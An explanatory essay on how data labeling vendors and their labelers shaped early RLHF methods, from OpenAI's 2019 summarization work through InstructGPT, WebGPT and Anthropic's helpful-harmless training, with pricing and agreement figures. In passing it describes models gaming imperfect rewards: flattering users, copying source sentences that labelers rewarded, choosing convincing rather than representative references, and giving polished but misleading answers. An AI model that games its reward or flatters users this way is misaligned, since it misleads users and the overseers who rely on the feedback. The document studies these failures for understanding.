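# How the commercial data labeling industry has shaped AI alignment methods

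## What do data labeling companies sell, and how do AI labs use it?

Data labeling means producing the human examples and judgments that machine-learning systems learn from. For an image recognizer, a label might be the word "cat" attached to a photograph. For a chatbot, it is more often an answer that a person wrote for the model to copy, or a person's judgment that one answer is better than another. The people who do this are called labelers, annotators, raters or contractors. AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the models and buy much of this work from vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit the labelers. The Verge's *You Could Be Next* attributes ChatGPT's fluency to thousands of people whom such vendors hired to write sample answers and grade its responses.

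AI alignment is the attempt to make a model act as its developers and users intend, and labs' methods for it rely partly on human judgment bought from data labeling companies. These companies may therefore influence what labs ask people, which people they ask, and when they use another model instead. Or they may simply have sold what the labs had already decided to buy. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how the training works and how the companies make money.

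### From a labeler's judgment to a trained model

A language model is first trained to predict text from web pages, which is a different skill from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the three-step procedure OpenAI used to address this, which produced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

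The procedure begins with demonstrations. A labeler receives a prompt, such as a request for a short story or a summary, and writes the answer the model should give. The lab then trains the model to imitate these answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step and hired about 40 contractors, through Scale and the freelancing site Upwork, to do the labeling for the whole procedure. Demonstrations are slow to write, and they give the model no examples of bad answers.

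Preference comparisons supply that. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and a labeler picks the better. The lab uses these choices to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and gives out a single number, the reward, written r. Training adjusts the reward model so as to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the comparisons:

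loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the logarithm is natural. The difference between the two rewards is the predicted log odds that a labeler will prefer the first answer to the second. If the rewards are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. If the first answer scores 1 point higher, the chance is σ(1), or about 73%. The loss is then 0.31 if the labeler chooses the first answer and 1.31 if the labeler chooses the second, in which case training pushes the two rewards closer together or reverses them.

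The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 5 to every reward would change nothing, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale to give the labelers' own demonstrations an average reward of zero. More important for alignment, the formula has no term for whether the chosen answer was true or who chose it. If labelers tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward for confidence goes up.

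The last step is reinforcement learning, and it needs no labelers at all. The model answers a fresh prompt (OpenAI used about 31,000), the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, though by this stage the feedback comes from a program that imitates the humans. Any imitation has gaps, and a model under enough pressure will find them. It may learn, for instance, to tell users that they have made an excellent point. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

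reward − β log(probability of the answer now / probability after supervised fine-tuning)

The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for drifting away from the version of the model trained on demonstrations. If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was in that version, the penalty is 2.3β.

A lab can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's outputs, train a new reward model, and repeat the process. This benefits vendors because each better model gives the lab a reason to order more comparisons.

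It also makes label quality a commercial matter. Suppose half the comparisons come from people clicking at random. If careful labelers would pick the first answer 73% of the time, it will be picked in about 62% of the mixed data, and the best-fitting reward gap will shrink from 1 to 0.47. The better answer still scores higher, but the lab needs more data to detect the difference. A bias that labelers share is worse, because more data from the same people will contain the same bias.

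### The vendors and how they charge

The oldest business model is the open crowd. Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005 as a marketplace for small tasks that people could do and computers could not. The customer posted a task and set the pay, and hundreds of strangers could work on pieces of it at once. To check quality, Amazon suggested giving the same task to several workers and comparing their answers. Amazon's *Pricing* page put its commission at 20% of what the worker received, plus another 20% for any task given to ten or more workers. A customer who paid a worker $1.00 therefore spent $1.20, or $1.40 if ten workers did the same task, so heavy cross-checking required more answers and each one cost more. Comparing answers works well for labeling photographs of cats, but much less well for a question of contract law that none of the workers can answer.

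Scale AI sold a managed workforce. Customers sent images or text through an API and received labels back, while Scale recruited and trained the workers and checked their work. *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025), an article for The Verge, traces the company's growth to the makers of self-driving cars, who needed people to draw boxes around stop signs and traffic cones. Workers drew the boxes on Scale's own platform, Remotasks, with software that automated part of the drawing. Scale's gross profit is the price of the labels minus the cost of producing them, so it rises with cheaper labor or better software. Customers could leave the labelers entirely to Scale, but OpenAI's researchers wrote detailed instructions for the InstructGPT labelers and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

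Edwin Chen founded Surge in 2020 after years as a dissatisfied buyer of labels at Google, Facebook and Twitter. In his launch announcement, *Surge*, Chen (2020) recalled waiting three months for an outside company to label 10,000 rows of text, then finding that half the labels were spam. The anecdote is part of a sales pitch and cannot be checked, but the complaint is specific and explains the product. Chen advertised "MTurk 2.0" with an "elite workforce" that customers could also call on in real time through a programming interface. Surge earns money by charging for use of the interface and by managing projects under contract, according to the research firm Sacra's *Surge AI*. It differs from Scale more in which workers it accepts than in how it charges. Dzieza and Field report that its labeling platform, Data Annotation Tech, recruits more narrowly, controls quality more tightly and pays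 around $30 an hour. According to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, labs could buy material for every stage of training, including comparisons in which the labeler explains the choice, and attempts to make a model break its safety rules.

Mercor began as a recruitment business. Brendan Foody and two school friends matched software engineers abroad with American start-ups. Their first client paid $500 a week for a developer, of which the founders kept roughly 30%, according to Contrary Research. Mercor used language models to read résumés and conduct interviews. In early 2024 Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, because labs wanted to teach their chatbots to code. When some of the recruits complained of missing pay, Foody decided to supply engineers to the labs directly. Sacra's *LinkedIn for data labelers* gives a going rate of $50 to $100 an hour for the doctors, lawyers and PhDs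 whom labs then wanted, and reports that Mercor at the time also charged a monthly subscription and a 30% fee when a customer hired a candidate full-time.

Handshake already had a list of people to recruit when it entered the same market, because it had run a job site for students and recent graduates since 2014. Data labeling vendors kept coming to it to find experts. In early 2025 it began competing with those vendors by selling the experts' work directly to labs.

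An expert marketplace of this kind takes a share of each worker's wage. If the share stays the same, it earns more from an hour of a cardiologist's time than from an hour of a student's, so its executives have a financial interest in arguing that models need cardiologists. The labs are no longer the only buyers. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, writes that Mercor now offers the same network of experts to ordinary companies that want to train and test their own models.

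### One bill, worked through

Vendors' headline revenue figures don't show how much of the money goes to contractors. Foody told TechCrunch in *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate* that Mercor's revenue includes everything customers pay, before contractors receive their part. Foody said that reporting gross revenue this way is common.

Cory Weinberg and Julia Hornstein of The Information saw Mercor's financial documents in July 2026 and reported gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese digest of their report, adds that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Other estimates for the industry are similar. Sacra's *Handshake vs Mercor* assumes that Handshake's AI business pays contractors 60 to 70% of its revenue, and *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (虎嗅网, 2026) gives the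 same range.

For the wage itself there is a figure from Mercor, which says that its contractors average $95 an hour, as quoted in *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor*. An hour of work then produces a bill like this:

| Contractor's share of the bill | Contractor receives | Lab pays | Mercor keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $95.00 | $158.33 | $63.33 |
| Two-thirds | $95.00 | $142.50 | $47.50 |
| 70% | $95.00 | $135.71 | $40.71 |

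The middle row is the best guess, although it combines a 2025 wage with a share reported in 2026. Mercor has to pay its own staff and recruit contractors out of what it keeps, so that amount is not profit. On the same terms, contractors received about $410 million of the $614 million.

The share of customers' payments that Mercor keeps has changed little. The founders kept about 30% of the $500 a week their first client paid. The digest of the Information report gives a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, of about 27% for 2025 and 33% for the second quarter of 2026. By the same measure, Amazon's basic commission on Mechanical Turk was a sixth of the customer's bill.

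The price of each judgment matters to a lab. If an expert needs fifteen minutes to compare two long answers carefully, each comparison costs about $36 at $142.50 an hour. InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts, and one such comparison for each would cost nearly $1.2 million. Actual prices will vary a good deal with the task, but a bill of that size gives a lab an obvious motive to look for a cheaper judge.

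Vendors also like to announce annualized revenue, which inflates the numbers. The Information explains that this typically means the past month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The $500 million in annualized revenue that Mercor's Foody announced in September 2025 therefore implied about $42 million billed in one month. At that year's margin, Mercor would have kept about $11 million of that after direct costs.

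### From images to chatbots to experts

The dates below come mainly from Dzieza and Field. The dates for Mechanical Turk come from The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* and from Amazon.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Amazon launches Mechanical Turk |
| Early 2010s | Large sets of crowd-labeled images show that machine learning works |
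| 2018 | Amazon repositions Mechanical Turk as a source of AI training data |
| 2019 | OpenAI researchers first apply RLHF to language models |
| 2020 | Chen founds Surge |
| 2022 | OpenAI publishes the InstructGPT paper and releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | Mercor launches |
| Early 2024 | Scale asks Mercor for 1,200 software engineers |
| Early 2025 | Handshake starts selling expert work to labs |
| June 2025 | Meta takes a 49% stake in Scale |
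| September 30, 2026 | Amazon closes Mechanical Turk |

### What counts as evidence of influence

Claims that each new kind of vendor in such a table brought about the next training method rest on three grades of evidence, some much more reliable than others.

Influence is *documented* when a lab says in its own publication that labeling changed its method. The InstructGPT paper contains a small, clear example. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine answers at a time instead of choosing between two. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but pairs from one ranking closely resemble each other. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfit, learning the peculiarities of its training data after a single pass. So they trained it on all the pairs from each prompt together instead.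 This shows only that the work of labeling affected the method, not that Scale's business interests did.

Influence is *reported* when the evidence for it comes from journalists or court papers. These sources cover matters that labs do not publish, such as prices, complaints and broken contracts. But they depend on who was willing to talk, and in this industry that is often a chief executive with a product to sell or a former worker with a grievance, though either may be right. A claim in a lawsuit is only one side's account until a court rules on it.

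The remaining grade is *inferred*, which applies when a vendor began to offer something, a lab's method changed at about the same time, and an observer connects the two. Timing alone cannot show cause. For example, expert marketplaces grew from 2024 on, while labs were training models for mathematics, law and code. According to Sacra, the labs' demand for experts created the opening for Mercor. But companies that had already signed up lawyers and physicists could have persuaded the labs that they needed them, or progress in training models to reason may have driven both the demand and the supply. The dates fit all three accounts equally well, so choosing between them requires other evidence, such as a methods section that gives the reason for the change or a record of who proposed it.

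## How did hired labelers change the first experiments with human feedback?

The best-documented case of labeling work changing an alignment method predates InstructGPT. In 2019, OpenAI researchers bought human judgments from Scale while their model was still training, and the resulting model mostly copied. They blamed this partly on how they had collected the judgments, and they collected them differently in their next project. OpenAI's papers record both the failure and the reasons for the change.

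In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used human feedback to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model, on four tasks. Two were style tasks in which the model continued a passage from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. The other two were summarizing Reddit posts and summarizing news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

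### Labels delivered while the model trained

OpenAI's software sent Scale a text with four possible continuations or summaries, and Scale sent back the number of the one a labeler thought best. Offering four at once made better use of the time a labeler spent reading the text. The researchers had first asked for scores from 1 to 10, but these made it hard to tell good labelers from bad ones. Two careful people would use the range differently, and scores drifted as the model changed. When most outputs earned a 7 or an 8, a labeler could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy, presumably something like always giving a 7. Earlier work on reward learning had already used comparisons, so labelers did not give OpenAI the idea, but the difficulty of supervising them was one reason it dropped numerical scores.

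With four options, the reward model predicts each choice like this:

chance that the labeler picks answer 1 = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄))

If answer 1 scores one point higher than the other three, and those three are tied, its chance of being chosen is e/(e + 3), or about 48%, compared with 25% if all four were tied. With only two answers, the formula reduces to the logistic one that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT.

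The researchers wanted labels during training because the model's output changes as it learns. A reward model that has seen only the original model's summaries may judge the new ones badly. So they retrained the reward model 19 times in the course of a run of two million practice answers, each time with fresh labels. Training paused whenever the labels fell behind this schedule:

labels due by answer n = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

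Some labels were collected before a run started. By the halfway point, three-quarters of the rest were due, so labelers had to work fastest early in the run.

Scale's quality checks were better suited to a task whose questions stayed the same. Scale first had a few trusted labelers answer questions, and kept the ones on which several of them agreed. It then hid these among the freelancers' questions as tests and removed freelancers who did badly. But the tests used the original model's outputs. As training changed the model, the real questions stopped looking like the tests, and an alert freelancer could have told them apart. Training also moved quickly, so by the time Scale identified a poor labeler, some of that person's answers might already have trained the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had ended.

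OpenAI was partly responsible for these problems, because Scale, the vendor, had reworked its usual quality system to meet OpenAI's deadlines. The researchers expected live collection to be crucial, so they demanded fast turnaround even for experiments that didn't need it.

Labelers also had no way to stop a training run that went wrong. In one run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored whatever labelers disliked. The error also reversed the penalty for drifting away from ordinary text, which kept the output fluent. Labelers gave sexually explicit text very low ratings, as instructed, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They later suggested that any labeler should be able to halt training, much as Toyota's assembly workers can stop the line by pulling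 a cord.

### What the labelers rewarded

For the style tasks, five thousand comparisons collected in advance worked about as well as comparisons collected live. Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% of the time for description.

The summarizing models used up to 60,000 labels. The model trained on all 60,000 copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news, yet labelers liked its summaries very much.

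| Labelers' choice | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model over human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text over human-written summary | 97% | 89% |
| Trained model over first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

In other words, 60,000 human judgments had produced a summarizer that lost to a rule anyone could program in a minute.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves and found that the copying model made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. A model trained only to imitate human-written summaries did so in 8 and 19. OpenAI had told Scale's labelers to penalize invented information but hadn't told them to penalize copying, so to some extent the labelers did what OpenAI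 asked.

That doesn't explain why the labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that labelers were mostly checking whether sentences appeared in the source, which is much quicker than judging whether a summary captures the point. Live collection had made quality control harder, and nobody caught the shortcut. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the results and did not time or interview labelers to confirm it. They also don't report whether Scale paid by the task, which would have rewarded speed.

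Agreement rates offer a more direct test, though the paper reports them inconsistently. According to its main text, researchers and labelers picked the same answer 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries. In the appendix's table, those are the rates at which labelers agreed with *each other*, and the rates between a researcher and a labeler are 44% and 38%. The table is more likely to be right, because it covers every pairing and the main text seems to repeat the wrong row. Either way, labelers agreed with researchers much more often than the 25% expected from random clicking, but much less often than researchers agreed among themselves, which was about 61% of the time.

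There is also slight evidence of the suspected shortcut in the table. On summaries, labelers agreed more with each other (46%, give or take 2 points) than with the researchers (38%, give or take 5), which could happen if they all used the same quick check. The margins are wide enough that the gap may be due to chance.

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that a new group of labelers also preferred the opening sentences of news articles to the human-written summaries. This time the researchers went through a sample of 143 cases and read the labelers' explanations for the 20 in which the opening had won by a wide margin. The explanations made sense. Thirteen of the 20 human-written summaries left out a key point, probably because news sites write such highlights for readers who have already seen the headline, and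 ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The 2019 labelers may therefore have been partly right about news articles, where the human summaries were a poor standard.

In 2019, labelers chose the first sentences of a Reddit post over its author's own summary 97% of the time, but in 2020 copied openings did poorly with labelers. Neither result involved a trained model, so a better model cannot explain the reversal. Better labeling might explain it, but Stiennon and colleagues had also filtered out many of the worst human summaries.

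### OpenAI takes over the supervision

For the 2020 project, OpenAI stopped collecting labels live. It sent labelers large batches of comparisons, retrained its models on everything collected so far, and then sent another batch. The slower turnaround left time to check the work. The 2019 team had already recommended batches, partly because of the labelers and partly because the live system was complicated and a bug in any part of it could break the whole run. Still, OpenAI was giving up the method that had scored better in 2019, though the scores came from the same labelers whose judgment was now in doubt. They had preferred summaries from the live-trained model to those from a model trained on 60,000 labels collected in advance, by 64% to 36% on Reddit and by a similar margin on news.

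The other change was to manage the labelers directly. Stiennon and colleagues began by comparing summaries themselves, then hired a few labelers and talked through their disagreements before writing instructions for everyone else. New recruits came from Upwork, Scale and another labeling company, Lionbridge. During paid training, they could see which summary the researchers had chosen for some comparisons, and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

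The task became slower. Labelers now compared two summaries instead of four, and before seeing the original post they had to write down what each summary seemed to mean. This step was meant to expose ambiguous wording, and it also kept labelers from starting by looking for sentences copied from the post. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were.

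OpenAI drew between 10 and 20% of the questions each labeler answered from a shared pool, so that it could track which labelers agreed with each other. Labelers could ask questions in a chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss a disagreement with a researcher by video call. OpenAI paid them by the hour rather than per comparison, and fired the weakest performers.

All this happened on a website that OpenAI had built for it. In 2019 Scale had sold OpenAI finished choices and handled quality itself. By 2020 Scale was just one of several sources of labelers, and OpenAI did the rest. The researchers thanked staff at Scale in their 2019 acknowledgments and dozens of contractors by name in 2020.

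By 2020, labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other, which had not been true in 2019. The raw agreement rates for the two years can't be compared directly, because random clicking matches a researcher 25% of the time with the four options used in 2019 and 50% with the two used in 2020. A fairer measure puts chance agreement at 0% and perfect agreement at 100%. On Reddit summaries in 2019, researchers' agreement with each other was 48% on this scale, and labelers' agreement with researchers was only 17%, using the table's figures. In 2020, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and labelers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time over the whole training set. Both rates convert to 46% on the scale, so the labelers had improved while the researchers had become no more consistent.

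Stiennon and colleagues give more prominence to a higher figure. On the comparisons that researchers had labeled most often, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error are 2 and 4 points respectively, so the two rates may well be equal.

The summaries also improved. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the new labels, beat the human-written Reddit summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. Training on feedback also no longer consistently increased copying. The larger feedback-trained model overlapped with its source slightly less than an imitation-only model of the same size, while the smaller one overlapped slightly more, by a measure based on pairs of adjacent words.

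Better supervision doesn't fully explain the drop in copying. The 2020 models were larger, and they had learned to imitate human summaries before any feedback began. Ziegler and colleagues had also tried that order with Scale's original labels, and the resulting model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. Starting with imitation would therefore have removed much of the copying even without better supervision. The agreement rates are better evidence for the new arrangement because they measure the labelers directly.

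The training set took thousands of labeler hours and a good deal of the researchers' own time. A fair test of feedback against imitation would have required using as much labeler time to write high-quality demonstrations, which Stiennon and colleagues write that they couldn't afford. Because of the cost of labor, OpenAI's influential early demonstration of RLHF left open whether the same money would have done as much good if people had simply written better summaries.

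### Why three opinions were not much better than one

A buyer worried about bad labels can ask several people the same question and take the majority answer. Stiennon and colleagues tried this on the comparisons for which they had enough labels. A single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and a majority of three agreed 77% of the time.

That is less than simple arithmetic would predict. Suppose each labeler is right with probability 0.72 and that one labeler's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. The majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

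0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 ≈ 0.81

One explanation for the missing four points is that labelers make the same mistakes. If all of them chose the same wrong answer in 21% of comparisons and otherwise erred independently, a majority of three would score about 77%, which matches the observed result. Under these assumptions, adding more labelers could not raise the score above 79%.

But this calculation assumes the researchers were always right, and they agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If their mistakes were also independent, each researcher was right about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. To agree with a researcher 72% of the time, a labeler must have been right about 82% of the time. A majority of three labelers would then be right 92% of the time and agree with a researcher 78% of the time, almost exactly what OpenAI observed. On the same assumptions, two labelers would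 agree with each other 71% of the time, and the observed figure was 72%. The modest gain from voting is therefore weak evidence that labelers shared mistakes, because noise in the researchers' own labels accounts for nearly all of the gap.

The researchers had trained the labelers to agree with them, so any blind spot the two groups shared would have counted as agreement. Researchers who discussed comparisons reached about 95% agreement, which may mean that they corrected their errors or only that they persuaded each other.

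Labelers' independent mistakes largely cancel out over a big dataset, so a lab usually does better to buy one label for each of three comparisons than three labels for one comparison. OpenAI mostly had each comparison labeled once, and found that leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model. Doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

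Buying more labels doesn't correct mistakes that labelers share. If the 2019 labelers rewarded copying because it was quick to check, another 60,000 of their judgments would have taught the model to copy more reliably. The 2020 dataset had 64,832 comparisons, hardly more than before, but OpenAI changed how labelers worked. A vendor that charges by volume has less reason to suggest that change than to suggest buying more labels.

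### The same arrangement for web search and chat

OpenAI kept the arrangement for WebGPT, a model that searched the web and wrote answers with references. The company first hired freelancers through Upwork and then turned to Surge for more (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021, *WebGPT*). Ten Upwork contractors supplied about 25% of the data and 46 Surge contractors about 75%. Candidates completed a paid trial of a few hours, and researchers checked their work by hand. OpenAI again paid by the hour. Labelers agreed with researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time.

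The five most productive contractors supplied about half the data. A demonstration took around 15 minutes and a comparison around 10, so the 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons add up to roughly 5,100 hours. If the top five worked at average speed, each put in over 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. People who spend that long on the task get very good at it, and their tastes strongly influence the reward model.

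The limits of the labelers also affected the design of the model. Nakano and colleagues made WebGPT collect references partly so that labelers could judge accuracy without "a difficult and subjective process of independent research". Labelers had to decide whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported each claim, which is easier than deciding whether the claim is true. The researchers recognized that a model trained this way has an incentive to pick references that labelers will find convincing, even when they don't fairly represent the evidence.

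The researchers seem to have remembered the copying episode, or at least worried about something similar. In a questionnaire, they asked contractors whether they had found any shortcuts for the task.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI again hired labelers through Scale and Upwork, about 40 in all. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well candidates could recognize potentially harmful answers and respond to sensitive prompts, and also considered how often they agreed with the researchers. They kept the team small so that they could stay in close contact with it. To save money, they had most comparisons labeled only once.

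The screened labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a separate group from the same vendors, without the screening test, to see whether people who had played no part in training would like the model. This group liked it about as much as the screened labelers did. They also agreed with each other more often, 77.3% of the time, so the screening didn't make labelers more consistent with each other.

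| Project | Labelers hired through | Labeler and researcher agree | Two labelers agree | Two researchers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2019 (four options) | Scale | 38% | 46% | 61% |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 (two options) | Upwork, Scale, Lionbridge | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Upwork, Surge | 74% | 73% | – |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Upwork, Scale | – | 72.6% | – |

Agreement stayed near 73% from 2020 on, even though the vendors and tasks changed. This suggests that OpenAI's own training of labelers mattered more than which company recruited them, though comparisons of this kind may also be hard enough to keep agreement near that level.

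Because the team was so small, the reward model might have learned the quirks of particular labelers. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by dividing their labelers into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and the choices of the group left out with 69.6%, so individual quirks made little difference. The test could not detect a bias shared by all five groups, which had been hired through the same process and worked from OpenAI's instructions.

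### Answers that needed checking only once

Surge had already helped OpenAI collect a different kind of data for GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school arithmetic problems with written solutions. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the dataset. Freelancers on Upwork wrote the first thousand problems, and OpenAI then used Surge to scale up the work. Contractors could start from problems suggested by GPT-3 or invent their own, and OpenAI measured how similar the problems were to warn those who reused a template.

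Quality control was much simpler than for summaries because an arithmetic problem has a right answer. A second worker solved every problem from scratch, and if the two final answers differed, OpenAI fixed the problem or discarded it. When OpenAI repeated the check on a smaller sample, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of problems, a far lower rate than in any summarization project.

An answer key also lets a lab label solutions without paying people to judge each one. Cobbe and colleagues used this approach to train a verifier, a model that estimates whether a solution is correct. They had another model write 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, and a program marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. This produced roughly 750,000 labels, more than eleven times as many as in the 2020 summary dataset, with no labeler involved after the problems were written.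 Researchers later used GSM8K for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the same kind of check trains the model directly.

Surge's documented role was as a supplier. Nothing in the paper indicates that the company proposed grading by final answer, which in the long run reduces the need for its labelers' judgment. Cobbe and colleagues also point out that some solutions reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and this method marks them correct.

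## Who decides what counts as a good answer: the lab, the vendor or the labeler?

OpenAI could throw out a faulty arithmetic problem because both workers were trying to find the same correct number. Advice on introducing a new dog to the family cat has no single correct answer, so somebody has to define a good one. The lab formally does this, but several parties handle its definition before it reaches the reward model, and each can change it.

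### From OpenAI's instructions to a labeler's ranking

For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers told labelers to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, and explained each word with examples. A helpful answer shouldn't assume that "football" means the American game. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer corrects the premise instead of calling the matter unclear. In borderline cases, labelers were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

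Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI changed what counted as a good answer while developing InstructGPT. They told labelers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were "what we really care about". Labelers therefore judged the finished model by different priorities from those its reward model had learned. The researchers did this knowingly, since teaching a model when to refuse raised design questions that they left for later. In most cases InstructGPT followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

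The vendor's role is the hardest to trace. In OpenAI's 2019 project, freelancers had to match the answers of Scale's trusted labelers to keep the work, even where OpenAI's researchers would have chosen differently. By the time of InstructGPT, OpenAI had taken over most of this, and its researchers amended confusing instructions themselves. If Scale's project managers added their own guidance, the InstructGPT paper has no record of it.

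Later documents give no more detail. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed what five companies had published about six families of models and found little on how the companies selected and trained labelers. If a vendor's manager rewrote a lab's guidelines, there could easily be no public record of it.

The labeler then has to apply the instructions to a stranger's request. OpenAI's labelers saw the prompt but not who had sent it or why, so they had to guess what the user wanted, and they skipped prompts that were too unclear. At first OpenAI asked them whether each answer was "potentially harmful". It replaced this question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violence, because labelers had to speculate too much about how someone might use the text.

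Labelers can also overapply an instruction. OpenAI asked its labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that too many unpredictable factors were involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labelers rewarded hedging and that the reward model picked this up. They didn't test this by training a model without the instruction, but it is a plausible example of a labeling instruction creating a habit in the model.

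### Anthropic leaves more to the labelers

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic took a different approach in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), they explain that they didn't want to prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, and mostly let labelers "interpret these concepts as they see fit". A labeler chatted with the model about any task that could be done in text. At each turn the model gave two replies, and the labeler picked the more helpful and honest one to continue with.

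The researchers found these labelers on Mechanical Turk and Upwork. They read the conversations of the roughly 20 most prolific Mechanical Turk workers, who had produced about 80% of the data at that point, and kept those who wrote well and varied their topics. They guessed, without testing it, that such people would also be good judges. OpenAI, by contrast, screened candidates by how closely their rankings of answers matched those of its own researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement.

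Anthropic had a practical reason for not filtering labelers by agreement. When labelers reviewed each other's conversations, those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because two sophisticated answers are hard to choose between. Filtering could therefore have removed the people having the most useful conversations.

The two labs also ended up with different kinds of people:

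| Survey of labelers | OpenAI, InstructGPT | Anthropic, regular team | Anthropic, wider pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 19 | 28 | 115 |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| University degree | 89% | 71% | 64% |

Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents to OpenAI's survey of its labelers, and Americans made up 17%. Anthropic recruited its Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, after spot checks suggested that the international pool produced worse data. Neither group resembles the world's chatbot users. OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

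Anthropic's labelers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, where random clicking would give 50%. Bai and colleagues called this poor compared with OpenAI's projects. But the reward model was better than this suggests. On a separate set of comparisons, it chose the answer Anthropic considered better 86% of the time, while people in another group's test averaged 75%. Those comparisons may have been easier than the ones in real conversations. Still, we would expect this result if many of the labelers' mistakes were independent and canceled out.

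The mistakes that didn't cancel out favored answers that looked better than they were. In the three cases where the reward model was most confidently wrong, it preferred a polished but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. One of these answers, a fluent explanation of American presidential elections, gave the number of electors as 270, which is actually the number needed to win. Labelers made a similar mistake, often choosing answers with web links that didn't work.

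Anthropic had warned labelers in its longer instructions that the model often made up websites. It also gave verdicts on sample answers, calling one that quoted a flight price the model couldn't have known "a terrible response". Its researchers discussed hard cases with their regular labelers on Slack. Anthropic was therefore less hands-off than its own description suggests, and differed from OpenAI mainly in not dismissing labelers for disagreeing.

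Anthropic's task design also shaped the model. In a second set of conversations, labelers tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and picked the *more* harmful reply. This was a thorough way to find faults, but it gave the model few examples of handling a nasty request well. Bai and colleagues believed this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have labelers pick the better reply instead.

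In both projects the lab, not a vendor, wrote the definition of a good answer. Anthropic used Mechanical Turk and Upwork, which are marketplaces, so it had no vendor's managers to go through.

### Labeler guidelines become a public document

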